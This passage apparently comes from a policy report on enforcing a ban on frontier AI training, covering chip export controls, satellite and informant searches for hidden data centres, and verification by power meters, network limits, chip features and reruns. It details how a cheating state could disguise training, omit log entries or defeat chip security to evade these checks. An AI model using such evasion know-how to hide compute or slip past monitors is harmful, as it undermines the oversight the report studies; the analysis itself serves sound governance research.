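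The last two rows are unrealistic for a single project, because many companies own these chips and use most of them for other work. But one tenth of China's total, 200,000 H100-equivalents, could reach 10^27 FLOP in about two months. Export controls therefore came too late to keep China below any of the compute thresholds drafters have proposed. They could still delay a system that needed 10^29 FLOP, which would take the same 200,000 chips 16 years.

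China's supply of AI computing power won't stay at its 2025 level, though. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If China kept a constant share of that market, its annual supply would grow tenfold in about two and a half years. Halving its share would delay that by only about nine months. Huawei's output could grow even on Anthropic's figures. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold in 2027 while Huawei's fell from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's, Huawei's output would still rise by a quarter. To hold a rival below a fixed threshold, the coalition would have to stop nearly all of this growth, including in Chinese production.

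A ban at home might also make the controls harder to maintain. Nvidia's finance chief said in November that the rental rule would not reduce the company's total revenue, because other customers were waiting for its chips (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). If the United States banned frontier training, some of those customers would need fewer chips, and Nvidia and its suppliers would have more reason to lobby for sales abroad.

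People disagree about whether the controls make China less willing to join a ban. An essay in the Cairo Review argues that the controls have blocked progress on an international safety regime, which can't work without China, and might give Beijing a reason to move against Taiwan. China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals, and after the November rule its commerce ministry promised further countermeasures. Anthropic argues instead that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. A rival with no chance of winning soon has less to lose by stopping.

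Whether chip restrictions could persuade China to accept a ban probably depends on what it would get by agreeing. If Washington says it will restrict chips whatever Beijing does, the restrictions give Beijing no reason to stop. A coalition could instead offer to sell chips for permitted uses to any country that accepted the ban and let others check how it used them. No government has made China such an offer. Beijing has also refused most of the H200 chips, which suggests that it might not give up much for American chips, and the offer will be worth less as Chinese chips improve.

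### Once China makes enough chips

The AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforced its controls poorly, and to become independent only in the late 2030s if it enforced them well and extended them to key equipment and parts. These dates are uncertain, and AI might speed up chip development. But they suggest that the controls could support a pause of several years but not a permanent ban.

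The United States and its allies can extend that period by restricting chipmaking machines, spare parts and repairs, because China will probably still need foreign equipment after it no longer needs foreign chips. This is the purpose of the Match Act. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories for frontier chips to remain impractical for some years because they are so large and complex, but China could build its factories openly, since no law or agreement forbids it.

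Once China can make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, foreign governments will have no supplies left to withhold. China's chips will also lack a location check that Washington could rely on, and Chinese companies could sell them to other countries that the coalition had refused to supply.

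## Finding data centres that nobody has declared

Export controls can't stop China from using chips it has already bought, smuggled or made. To stop a forbidden training run on those chips, a foreign government first has to find them. That is easy when a company advertises its data centre and much harder when the facility is undeclared. A treaty wouldn't remove this problem, because inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. But governments can do much of the searching without a treaty, and their chances of finding a site depend mainly on its size.

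### What gives a data centre away

A data centre turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, so it needs a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group maps AI data centres from public sources, lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories in satellite images: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county, found a large area of newly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. Because they can see land being cleared and roofs going on, they often learn of a site well before anyone can train a model in it.

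Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two large fans each. From these, Epoch AI calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit. In Wisconsin, however, the researchers mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which was far too high. Satellites can also measure heat, as the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes.

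A data centre would appear in electricity records as a large load that barely changes between day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. However, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock, and a site with its own power plant may not appear in a utility's records. Permits can fill some of these gaps, because American developers usually need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and many local governments put these permits online.

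Spies, defectors and whistleblowers can reveal what a building is for, which a photograph may not show. Signals intelligence (intercepting communications or breaking into computer networks) can do the same if it picks up plans or equipment orders. It is less likely to detect the training itself, because most of the data traffic from training stays inside the data centre.

| Method | What it can reveal | Does it need the host state's consent? |
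|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling, generators, substations | No |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features in more detail | Yes, unless the flight is covert |
| Electricity records | Large, steady demand | Yes, unless someone leaks or steals them |
| Permits | Location and planned power | No, if the host publishes them |
| Chip sales and customs records | Who bought chips, and how many | No, for records the searching state can obtain at home |
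| Informants | Location, purpose and users | No |
| Signals intelligence | Plans, purchases and communications | No |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions | Yes, unless an agent places them secretly |

A government can use every method in the table to look for a data centre that a company is hiding on its territory. Foreigners have a harder search when the host government is hiding the data centre, because it can close its airspace, withhold permit and power records, and imprison informants. A ban in the host country therefore makes a hidden project easier to detect as well as illegal. Ground sensors are of little use in a search, because someone has to suspect a particular site before putting a sensor near it.

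### How small a site can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how detection changes for smaller data centres. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs large chillers or an array of cooling towers, which look out of place on a building that size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of this size if nobody is trying to hide them.

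A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW and can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. It draws about 100 kW, which is unremarkable because millions of American businesses use a similar amount.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish how well the method works on small facilities, because a classifier that detects half of such facilities would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The method's usefulness also depends on its false alarm rate. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, analysts in a country with 5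 million commercial buildings would have 5,000 false leads to check.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure could also be too optimistic. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Amazon wasn't trying to hide these sites from satellites, and Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as newer chips pack more power into the same space.

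Large sites stand out partly because there are few of them. Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An intelligence agency could study each site above 10 MW individually. The numbers will have grown since, and the estimate probably missed many Chinese sites.

Deliberate concealment makes all of this less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. They are also very uncertain how much concealment could achieve. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 130 MW, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Hiding that much power and heat from satellites would take considerable effort, and the people doing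 the work could reveal the site.

Informants are most useful against large projects because more people know about them. Suppose 200 people know about a secret site and each has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 87%. It falls to about 18% if only 20 people know, or if 200 know but fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%. Splitting a project into many small sites makes each one harder to detect but may involve more people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a network of tens of thousands of sites, and argues that nobody could guarantee the silence of every technician who set them up and maintained them.

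### Counting chips

An enforcer can look for chips rather than buildings, starting with the number that factories have sold and trying to account for each one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this using company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. In the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten used, the world had AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, including small companies and unknown buyers.

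Locating the chips was harder. The data centres that Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* dates that share to November 2025. By 3 December 2026 the group estimated its coverage at 46%, with a range of 30% to 79%. A small research group roughly tripled its coverage in a year using mostly public sources, so a state with spies and its own satellites could presumably do better. The other 54% isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites and hasn't tried to list them all. But most of the sites it has found are in the United States, where companies talk to investors and local governments publish permits, so its success there is weaker evidence of how much it could find in China.

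Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips in one place would draw about a gigawatt, as much as some of the largest sites Epoch AI has mapped, so an owner hiding them would almost certainly have to spread them out. Keeping each site to 10,000 chips would require a hundred sites.

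Even a million may be too low a limit. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China leave out smuggled chips, which probably number in the hundreds of thousands. Chips can also be in an unknown place even when their owner is known. A Chinese cloud company could openly own 500,000 chips and put 50,000 of them in a secret facility for the government without changing the ownership records.

Chip records are more useful if the enforcer keeps them from the beginning. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went to a monitored data centre, investigators would only have to search for chips that were already missing when monitoring began. The United States and its allies could track the chips they make, but they can't track Huawei's chips from the factory without China's cooperation. Each year of Chinese production would therefore add untracked chips, and foreign governments could only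 estimate how many.

### What a hidden site could train

The danger of a hidden site depends on how quickly it could pass the compute threshold. The table assumes that each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about a fifth of its rated speed. This is more cautious than the half assumed in earlier examples. At half the rated speed, every time in the table would be about 60% shorter.

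| Chips at the site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |

Searching for buildings can't enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A site whose cooling looks like a hospital's could exceed that limit in a month, and a single container could do so in under a year. Enforcing it would require a government to know where nearly every chip was. Scher and colleagues therefore want states to declare their chips and move them into monitored facilities, but foreign governments can't make China do that through satellite surveillance.

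Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit of 10^25 is only a little easier to enforce. A site with 10,000 chips, which satellites would probably find, would take a month to exceed it, but a site with 1,000 chips could do so in ten months. At 10^26, where the California and New York laws begin to apply, the larger site would take ten months and a smaller one much longer. An outsider would have a fair chance of noticing the site in time, unless its owner tried to hide it.

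Miotti et al. and Aguirre both propose a limit of 10^27 operations, which is the closest match to what outsiders can detect. A violator would need close to 100,000 chips to reach that limit within a year, and a hidden site with 10,000 chips would take eight years. But Miotti et al. also propose a limit on processing speed equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, which is half the size of the sites that satellites can reliably find. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher and would be easier to police.

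As chips improve, a site will be able to do more computation without becoming easier to detect. Satellites detect a site by its cooling equipment, which depends on its power use, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computation per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site with chips three years newer than the H100 could hold the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s instead of 10,000, and would reach 10^27 operations in two years instead of eight.

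An enforcer could begin with a limit it can police and lower it later. Scher and colleagues discuss a version of their agreement that covers large clusters first and smaller ones as intelligence agencies get better at finding them. States could use the delay to hide chips, however. They compare this approach with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because those were hard to detect. American and Soviet negotiators had argued over how many inspections a year a full ban would need. According to War on the Rocks, each side's number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty its government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

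Governments would have to make the same judgement about hidden data centres. In the earlier example of two states that had promised to stop, a one-in-three chance of being caught was enough to deter cheating. Satellites and informants could plausibly provide that chance of detecting a site of 100,000 chips. But a government that expects a single hidden project to cause human extinction would want a much higher chance of finding it.

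### The case for national monitoring

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without other countries' cooperation. The agencies would combine satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources, and records from the chip supply chain. The institute also proposed that the NSA, CIA and FBI set up a joint organisation to watch Chinese laboratories, regulators and chip companies and warn American leaders of any dangerous project under way.

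The Institute's main argument is that an agreement on AI would be worthless if one side had a large data centre it hadn't reported. Nuclear inspectors already rely partly on voluntary tips from intelligence agencies to look for secret facilities, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but foreign intelligence exposed its underground enrichment plant at Fordow, which the United States, Britain and France had watched for years before they revealed it in 2009.

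Even without an agreement, the same tools could help the United States enforce its export controls, estimate how far China's progress had slowed, and decide whether to resume its own work. Agencies would need time to recruit sources and learn what unfamiliar sites look like, so a government that waited until it had passed a ban would start late.

Secret intelligence is harder to use in public, however. An agency may not want to reveal how it found a site, and other governments may not trust its conclusions without proof. In 2003 the United States showed the UN Security Council satellite photographs and intercepted conversations as evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A coalition would be more convincing if several members collected evidence independently, or if outsiders could check part of the claim against commercial satellite images.

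Even a correctly identified data centre may be used only for permitted work. The same chips can train a forbidden model, run a permitted one or recommend videos, and the building looks much the same from above, so satellite images can't show how the chips are being used. Epoch AI often can't tell who is using the sites it has mapped, even in the United States. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how its owner uses it.

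## Checking what known chips are used for

Serving an old model to customers and training a banned one use the same basic arithmetic, so an enforcer needs evidence from inside a data centre, or from people who work there, to tell which one it is doing. Researchers call the methods for collecting this evidence "verification".

| Check | What it can detect | Access needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
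| Operator's log of jobs | Forbidden runs that the operator admits to; claims that conflict with other evidence | The operator's records | Ready |
| Inspectors and cameras | Missing, added or rewired chips | Entry to the building | Ready |
| Power measurement | Work that differs from what the operator declared | A meter on the supply, and sometimes brief access to code | Trials on single chips; simulations of whole sites |
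| Network limits and recorders | Traffic typical of large training runs | Control of cables and network equipment | Limits possible with existing equipment; full recording only proposed |
| Monitoring features on chips | The code, data and models a chip has processed | Secure chips, possibly new ones | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Rerunning samples of work | False entries in the log | Code, data and saved models, on trusted machines | Small experiments |
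| Training records | False claims about how a developer made a model | The same | Small experiments |

### Logs, inspectors and cameras

Most plans start with a log, in which the operator declares every job, the chips it used and how long it ran. For a training run, the log would also include the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way. Scher and Thiergart estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that operators could set up such logs within a year. Few violators would log a forbidden run honestly, but even a false log commits the operator to a specific account that inspectors can compare with other evidence.

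Inspectors could start work with existing technology. They would count the chips, check them against the operator's list, and install cameras so that nobody could remove or rewire chips unnoticed. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, and five include tamper-proof cameras. Cameras can't record what software is running, but inspectors could find out by reading the code. Scher and Thiergart point out that this kind of access can make up for immature technology.

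Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could keep a fully monitored site under control. If the inspectors couldn't establish what some chips were doing, they would have those chips switched off and, as a last resort, close the whole site. They would need the host government's backing, because they couldn't switch anything off in a country whose government wanted the forbidden run to continue.

### Measuring power

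In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again, often about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Serving users produces a less regular pattern, because requests arrive at different times and vary in length.

Two trials in 2026 trained software to recognise the difference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into one chip, and their software was 97% accurate on types of model it had not seen before. Rahman and Tajdari's software reached 98% accuracy with readings from nine types of chip. When the researchers disguised the training, the detection rate fell as low as 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's trial and 48% in Gargiulo and Kulp's, although a second test in Gargiulo and Kulp's trial restored it to at least 98%.

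*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learned the normal current of one Nvidia H200 chip while it was idle or serving a small model, and flagged anything else, rather than learning what training looks like. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In another test, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training within permitted work. The software detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

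These results are impressive, but the experiment was much easier than monitoring a data centre. It used a single chip and a tiny model, and the disguises didn't adapt to the detector. The chip was busy for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours, so the false alarm rate under a normal load is uncertain. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 individually monitored chips. An alarm also shows only that the work was unlike the declared work, which could have an innocent explanation.

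The method depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. Kimpson found that if an operator secretly trained a model while inspectors made those recordings, the monitor could later miss hidden training without giving any sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly run known training jobs to test whether the monitor still detected them.

A single power meter for the whole building would be more practical than one for each chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. But over a full day, the meter caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, an inspectorate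 watching 1,000 sites would have about one false alarm a day. Nobody has tested the method on a real data centre.

In small experiments, the disguise also meant that the operator needed 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model. That might deter a company, but Scher and Thiergart assume the opponent is a state that has physical access to the chips and spends billions of dollars on forbidden AI, and perhaps billions more on defeating the checks. They want verification to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. The disguise in the simulation multiplied the computation by less than four, so power measurement wouldn't meet their standard by itself.

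Power readings are even less useful for measuring how much computation has taken place, because the energy per operation depends on the type of calculation. The same three researchers tested this on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, the readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster.

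With the strictest additional checks, including reruns of the declared work, that limit fell to 5.9%. If the same percentage applied to 100,000 H100s, the undetectable work could reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months at the chips' rated speed. This is an upper limit that assumes every condition favors the cheater, but it suggests power readings are better suited to enforcing high compute thresholds than low ones.

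### Limiting and recording network traffic

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on network speed one of the most promising checks if governments need something soon. Inspectors would divide a site's chips into groups of, say, 128. The chips in a group could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. Each group could still serve users, because text takes little data. A group producing 100,000 words a second, at five bytes a word, would send out half a megabyte a second.

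Training across many groups requires far more traffic, because the groups have to share corrections to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one full set of corrections is as large as the model, about two terabytes. Sending it at half a megabyte a second would take more than six weeks, and a training run needs thousands of such exchanges. In practice the gap is smaller, because developers can compress the corrections or share them less often, and they are getting better at both. The limits would also hinder some permitted work, such as generating video.

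A group could also train a model by itself. At half their rated speed, 128 H100s would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues in about three months, though they would need 25 years to reach 10^26. The draft also allows limits on how fast the chips can run, which would lengthen those times but slow permitted work too.

Inspectors could record the traffic as well as limit it. Baker and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a connection between servers carries around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a recorder would have to save random samples. Recording the even faster traffic between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the link between a data centre's computers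 and the outside world, which is easier to record. This would cover what enters and leaves the site, but inspectors would have to infer what happened inside.

### Monitoring features on the chip

The location checks in the Chip Security Act would help establish where a chip is, and other features could record what it does. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, which could produce a signed certificate for every job. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially.

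These features could give inspectors the most complete view of a chip's work, but the operator physically holds the chip and may find a way to alter it. Such features have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security component with a laptop in 2020, and 55 weaknesses that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

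Engineers could instead put a small monitoring computer next to each AI chip and seal both in a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that designing and testing this could take less than two years, and that making the boxes and fitting them to existing chips would take about another year. Each side would then have to be convinced that the other had not hidden a weakness in the design.

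### Rerunning samples of the work

Inspectors can test a log by picking segments at random, rerunning them on trusted machines with the logged code and data, and comparing the results with those the operator saved. Suppose 1% of the segments are illicit, and a rerun always exposes an illicit segment. The chance that 300 randomly chosen segments are all legitimate is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching at least one illicit segment. They need about 300 reruns for that chance whether the log contains a hundred thousand segments or a billion.

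But a large site with 100,000 H100s running at half their rated speed would perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in a year. An illicit 1% of that would be three times Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit of 10^25. To have the same 95% chance of catching a run of 10^24 operations, inspectors would have to rerun about 9,000 segments.

An honest operator can also fail the test, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round the results differently, so a rerun doesn't always match exactly. If 1% of an honest operator's segments failed to match, the operator would have a 95% chance of at least one failure, the same as the cheat in the example. Inspectors therefore need to know how much variation is normal. Baker and colleagues think operators could control this variation cheaply when running a finished model, but there is less evidence that they could do so during training.

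The larger problem is that sampling tests only what is in the log. If the operator leaves out half of the illicit segments, the inspectors' chance of catching one falls from 95% to about 78%. If the operator leaves out all of them, the chance is zero even if the inspectors rerun the entire log, because every entry in it is genuine.

Inspectors therefore also have to show that the log accounts for nearly all of the chips' time. If they can account for only 90% of the capacity of a site with 100,000 H100s, the rest is equivalent to 10,000 chips working full time. At half their rated speed, those could reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months. The gap is hard to close because developers often have legitimate reasons to use extra computation, such as repeating calculations during training to save memory. A run that needs 10^25 operations in theory might use 1.5 × 10^25 in practice, and a developer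 who wanted to cheat could claim the same overhead and use it for hidden work.

Developers could use similar records to prove how they made a particular model, for example to show that its training stayed below a compute threshold. Inspectors would check the records by rerunning short stretches of training between saved copies of the model. A dishonest developer might invent a convincing history afterwards, so researchers have proposed further tests, such as checking that each saved copy has memorised the data it was most recently trained on. These tests have had only limited trials, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that rerunning is one to five years from being ready. Even a perfect record of one model doesn't rule out that the developer trained another on the same chips.

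### Combining six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work happened, that it complied with the rules, that known chips did no undeclared work, and that no large groups of chips are hidden. A cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so rerunning declared work carefully doesn't make up for an incomplete log.

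They propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

- security features on the chips
- network recorders
- physical sensors such as power meters, together with reruns on trusted machines
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The layers have different weaknesses. Features on the chip provide the most detail, but a state might tamper with them. A power meter under the inspectors' control is harder to tamper with through software, but it shows only roughly what the chips are doing. Whistleblowers need no new technology and may know about both the forbidden run and any attempt to defeat the equipment. There may be many of them, since OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. But a secret project could use a smaller, more loyal team, and will need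 fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

Three independent layers that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have an 87.5% chance of catching it. But a state could weaken several layers at once, because it controls the building, can punish the staff and may own the chip factory. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that violators will probably be able to get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They consider whistleblowers and interviews the most readily available layers, but are uncertain how effective they would be.

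### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Checks that provide stronger evidence of what chips are used for also tend to expose more sensitive information. A power meter reveals little about a model. Inspectors who can read the code and open saved copies of the model can learn far more, but they might also steal the model, its training methods, or customers' data. If the armed forces use the same data centre, the inspectors might learn about military plans. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments could come to consider this information as sensitive as the locations of their nuclear weapons. A state might therefore refuse an inspection even if it was complying with the ban.

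One way to reduce the risk is to let a lot of information into a trusted computer but very little out. The inspecting state would supply and run the machines, while the host would control the room, including every cable and everyone who leaves. The machines would report only whether each segment passed. Three hundred of these results are 300 bits, whereas a model with a trillion weights is about 16 trillion bits. The host would still have to be sure that the machines had no hidden transmitter, and the inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with them.

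AI could do some of the inspecting. An AI auditor could investigate a suspicious result as a person would, and the two governments could then erase its memory. They would first have to agree on a model they both trusted, which may be hard when its developer is subject to one of them.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow different checks for data centres that are sensitive for national security. This would make the ban easier for armed forces to accept, but it would also give a government an obvious place to put a forbidden project unless those checks were equally effective.

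States have shared dangerous information before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, although that could have helped an attacker. Access to a model's weights is different because anyone who copies them has the model, whereas learning a base's location didn't give an inspector the missiles there.

### Getting consent abroad

A government can make all of these checks a legal condition of operating a data centre at home. Companies are also weaker opponents than the state Scher and Thiergart imagine, because they can't jail employees for talking to inspectors. Abroad, national intelligence is the only one of Baker and colleagues' six layers designed to work without the host government's cooperation. The others need that government's consent, or at least its tolerance.

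Consent can come from a private contract. A cloud company could require foreign customers to let auditors examine their computing jobs, much as Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators. This works if the local government doesn't object. But China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval, so a Chinese company couldn't on its own promise American officials full access. A contract would be even less useful against a project run by the government.

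Exporters could also make inspection a condition of selling chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers site visits and live video tours in which an auditor directs the camera, and suggests using export controls to test methods for later AI agreements. There is a modest precedent in China, where American officials, accompanied by Chinese officials, have visited some buyers of controlled goods since an exchange of letters in 2004. These visits mainly check that the buyer is genuine and still has the goods, which is far less than reading code or rerunning jobs.

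The United States has obtained deeper access by threatening something China valued more. In 2020 Congress passed a law that could remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if US inspectors couldn't examine their auditors' work. Two years later China signed a non-treaty agreement, and US inspectors reviewed the audit files in Hong Kong.

Chip sales may not provide as much leverage. Beijing has already kept most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland, and in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in another chip, the H20. A sale condition also covers only the chips in that sale, so chips already in China or made by Huawei would remain outside the arrangement unless Beijing agreed to include them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly notes that checks on chip use can't prevent training in secret data centres.

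A reciprocal political deal could cover all of a country's declared chips. The best precedent is the Stockholm Document of 1986, in which 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to let one another inspect military exercises. The document was politically binding but not a treaty. In 1987, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, but they observed troops in the field, and the Soviet Union did not have to show them anything as easy to copy as an AI model.

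The United States would also have to admit Chinese inspectors. A president can promise this, but private companies own most of the data centres, so Congress would probably have to require them to let the inspectors in. Because many alarms will be ambiguous, the deal would need to go beyond routine visits and let inspectors ask for an explanation, examine the suspicious job and, if still unsure, have the chips paused while they investigated.

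A government can therefore consent to inspections without a treaty, but it can also withdraw that consent. If China expelled the inspectors, the United States would at least know that something was wrong. How long it had to respond would depend on the threshold. After the inspectors left, a project with 100,000 H100s would need months to reach 10^27 FLOP but little more than a day to reach 10^25.

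## Keeping the threshold effective as training gets cheaper

A compute threshold weakens over time even if everyone obeys it. Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP next year will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount today. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and they usually measure it by how much less computation developers need each year to match an older model. To keep banning the same level of capability, a state has to lower its threshold at that rate and search for ever smaller data centres.

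### How fast the requirement falls

Scher and colleagues assume in the MIRI draft that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. They took the figure from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, with the training time unchanged. Chips also do more computation per watt each year, so the project's power draw would fall from 130 MW to about 6 MW in two years, below the roughly 10 MW at which satellites can reliably find a site.

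Newer estimates are mostly higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025, found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year among models from 2023 to 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found a median factor of about ten a year, with results ranging from two to 400. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the evidence published by Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho guessed a factor of ten a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two and 50.

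| Annual fall in computation needed | Chips needed now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 6,300 |
| 3× (MIRI draft) | 100,000 | 33,000 | 11,000 | 1,200 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The last figure in the table, tenfold progress a year, is hard to believe. Ho points out that it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and had a broadly similar design. Either such rates don't last, or they include something besides better algorithms. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data, including text generated by stronger models.

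The estimates also measure different things. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, while MIRI's later analysis includes fine-tuning and measures catch-up, meaning how quickly developers match a level that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than going first because followers can train on the leading model's answers and know that the goal is achievable. Catch-up rates are a good guide to how soon a small project could equal today's best models, but they probably overstate how quickly it could build a forbidden system, because it would have no such system to copy.

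The data are also thin. MIRI's results for different capability levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable for that reason, and noted that developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks. But the critic also predicted that the computation needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year. Both sides expected faster catch-up than the MIRI draft assumes.

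A compute limit might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. The larger change was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. In the experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If future methods follow this pattern, developers below a threshold would gain less from them. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI limit, so applying their results near that limit is a long extrapolation.

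Developers also differ in efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. A threshold strict enough for an average company could therefore be too loose for the most efficient one.

### Improving a model after pre-training

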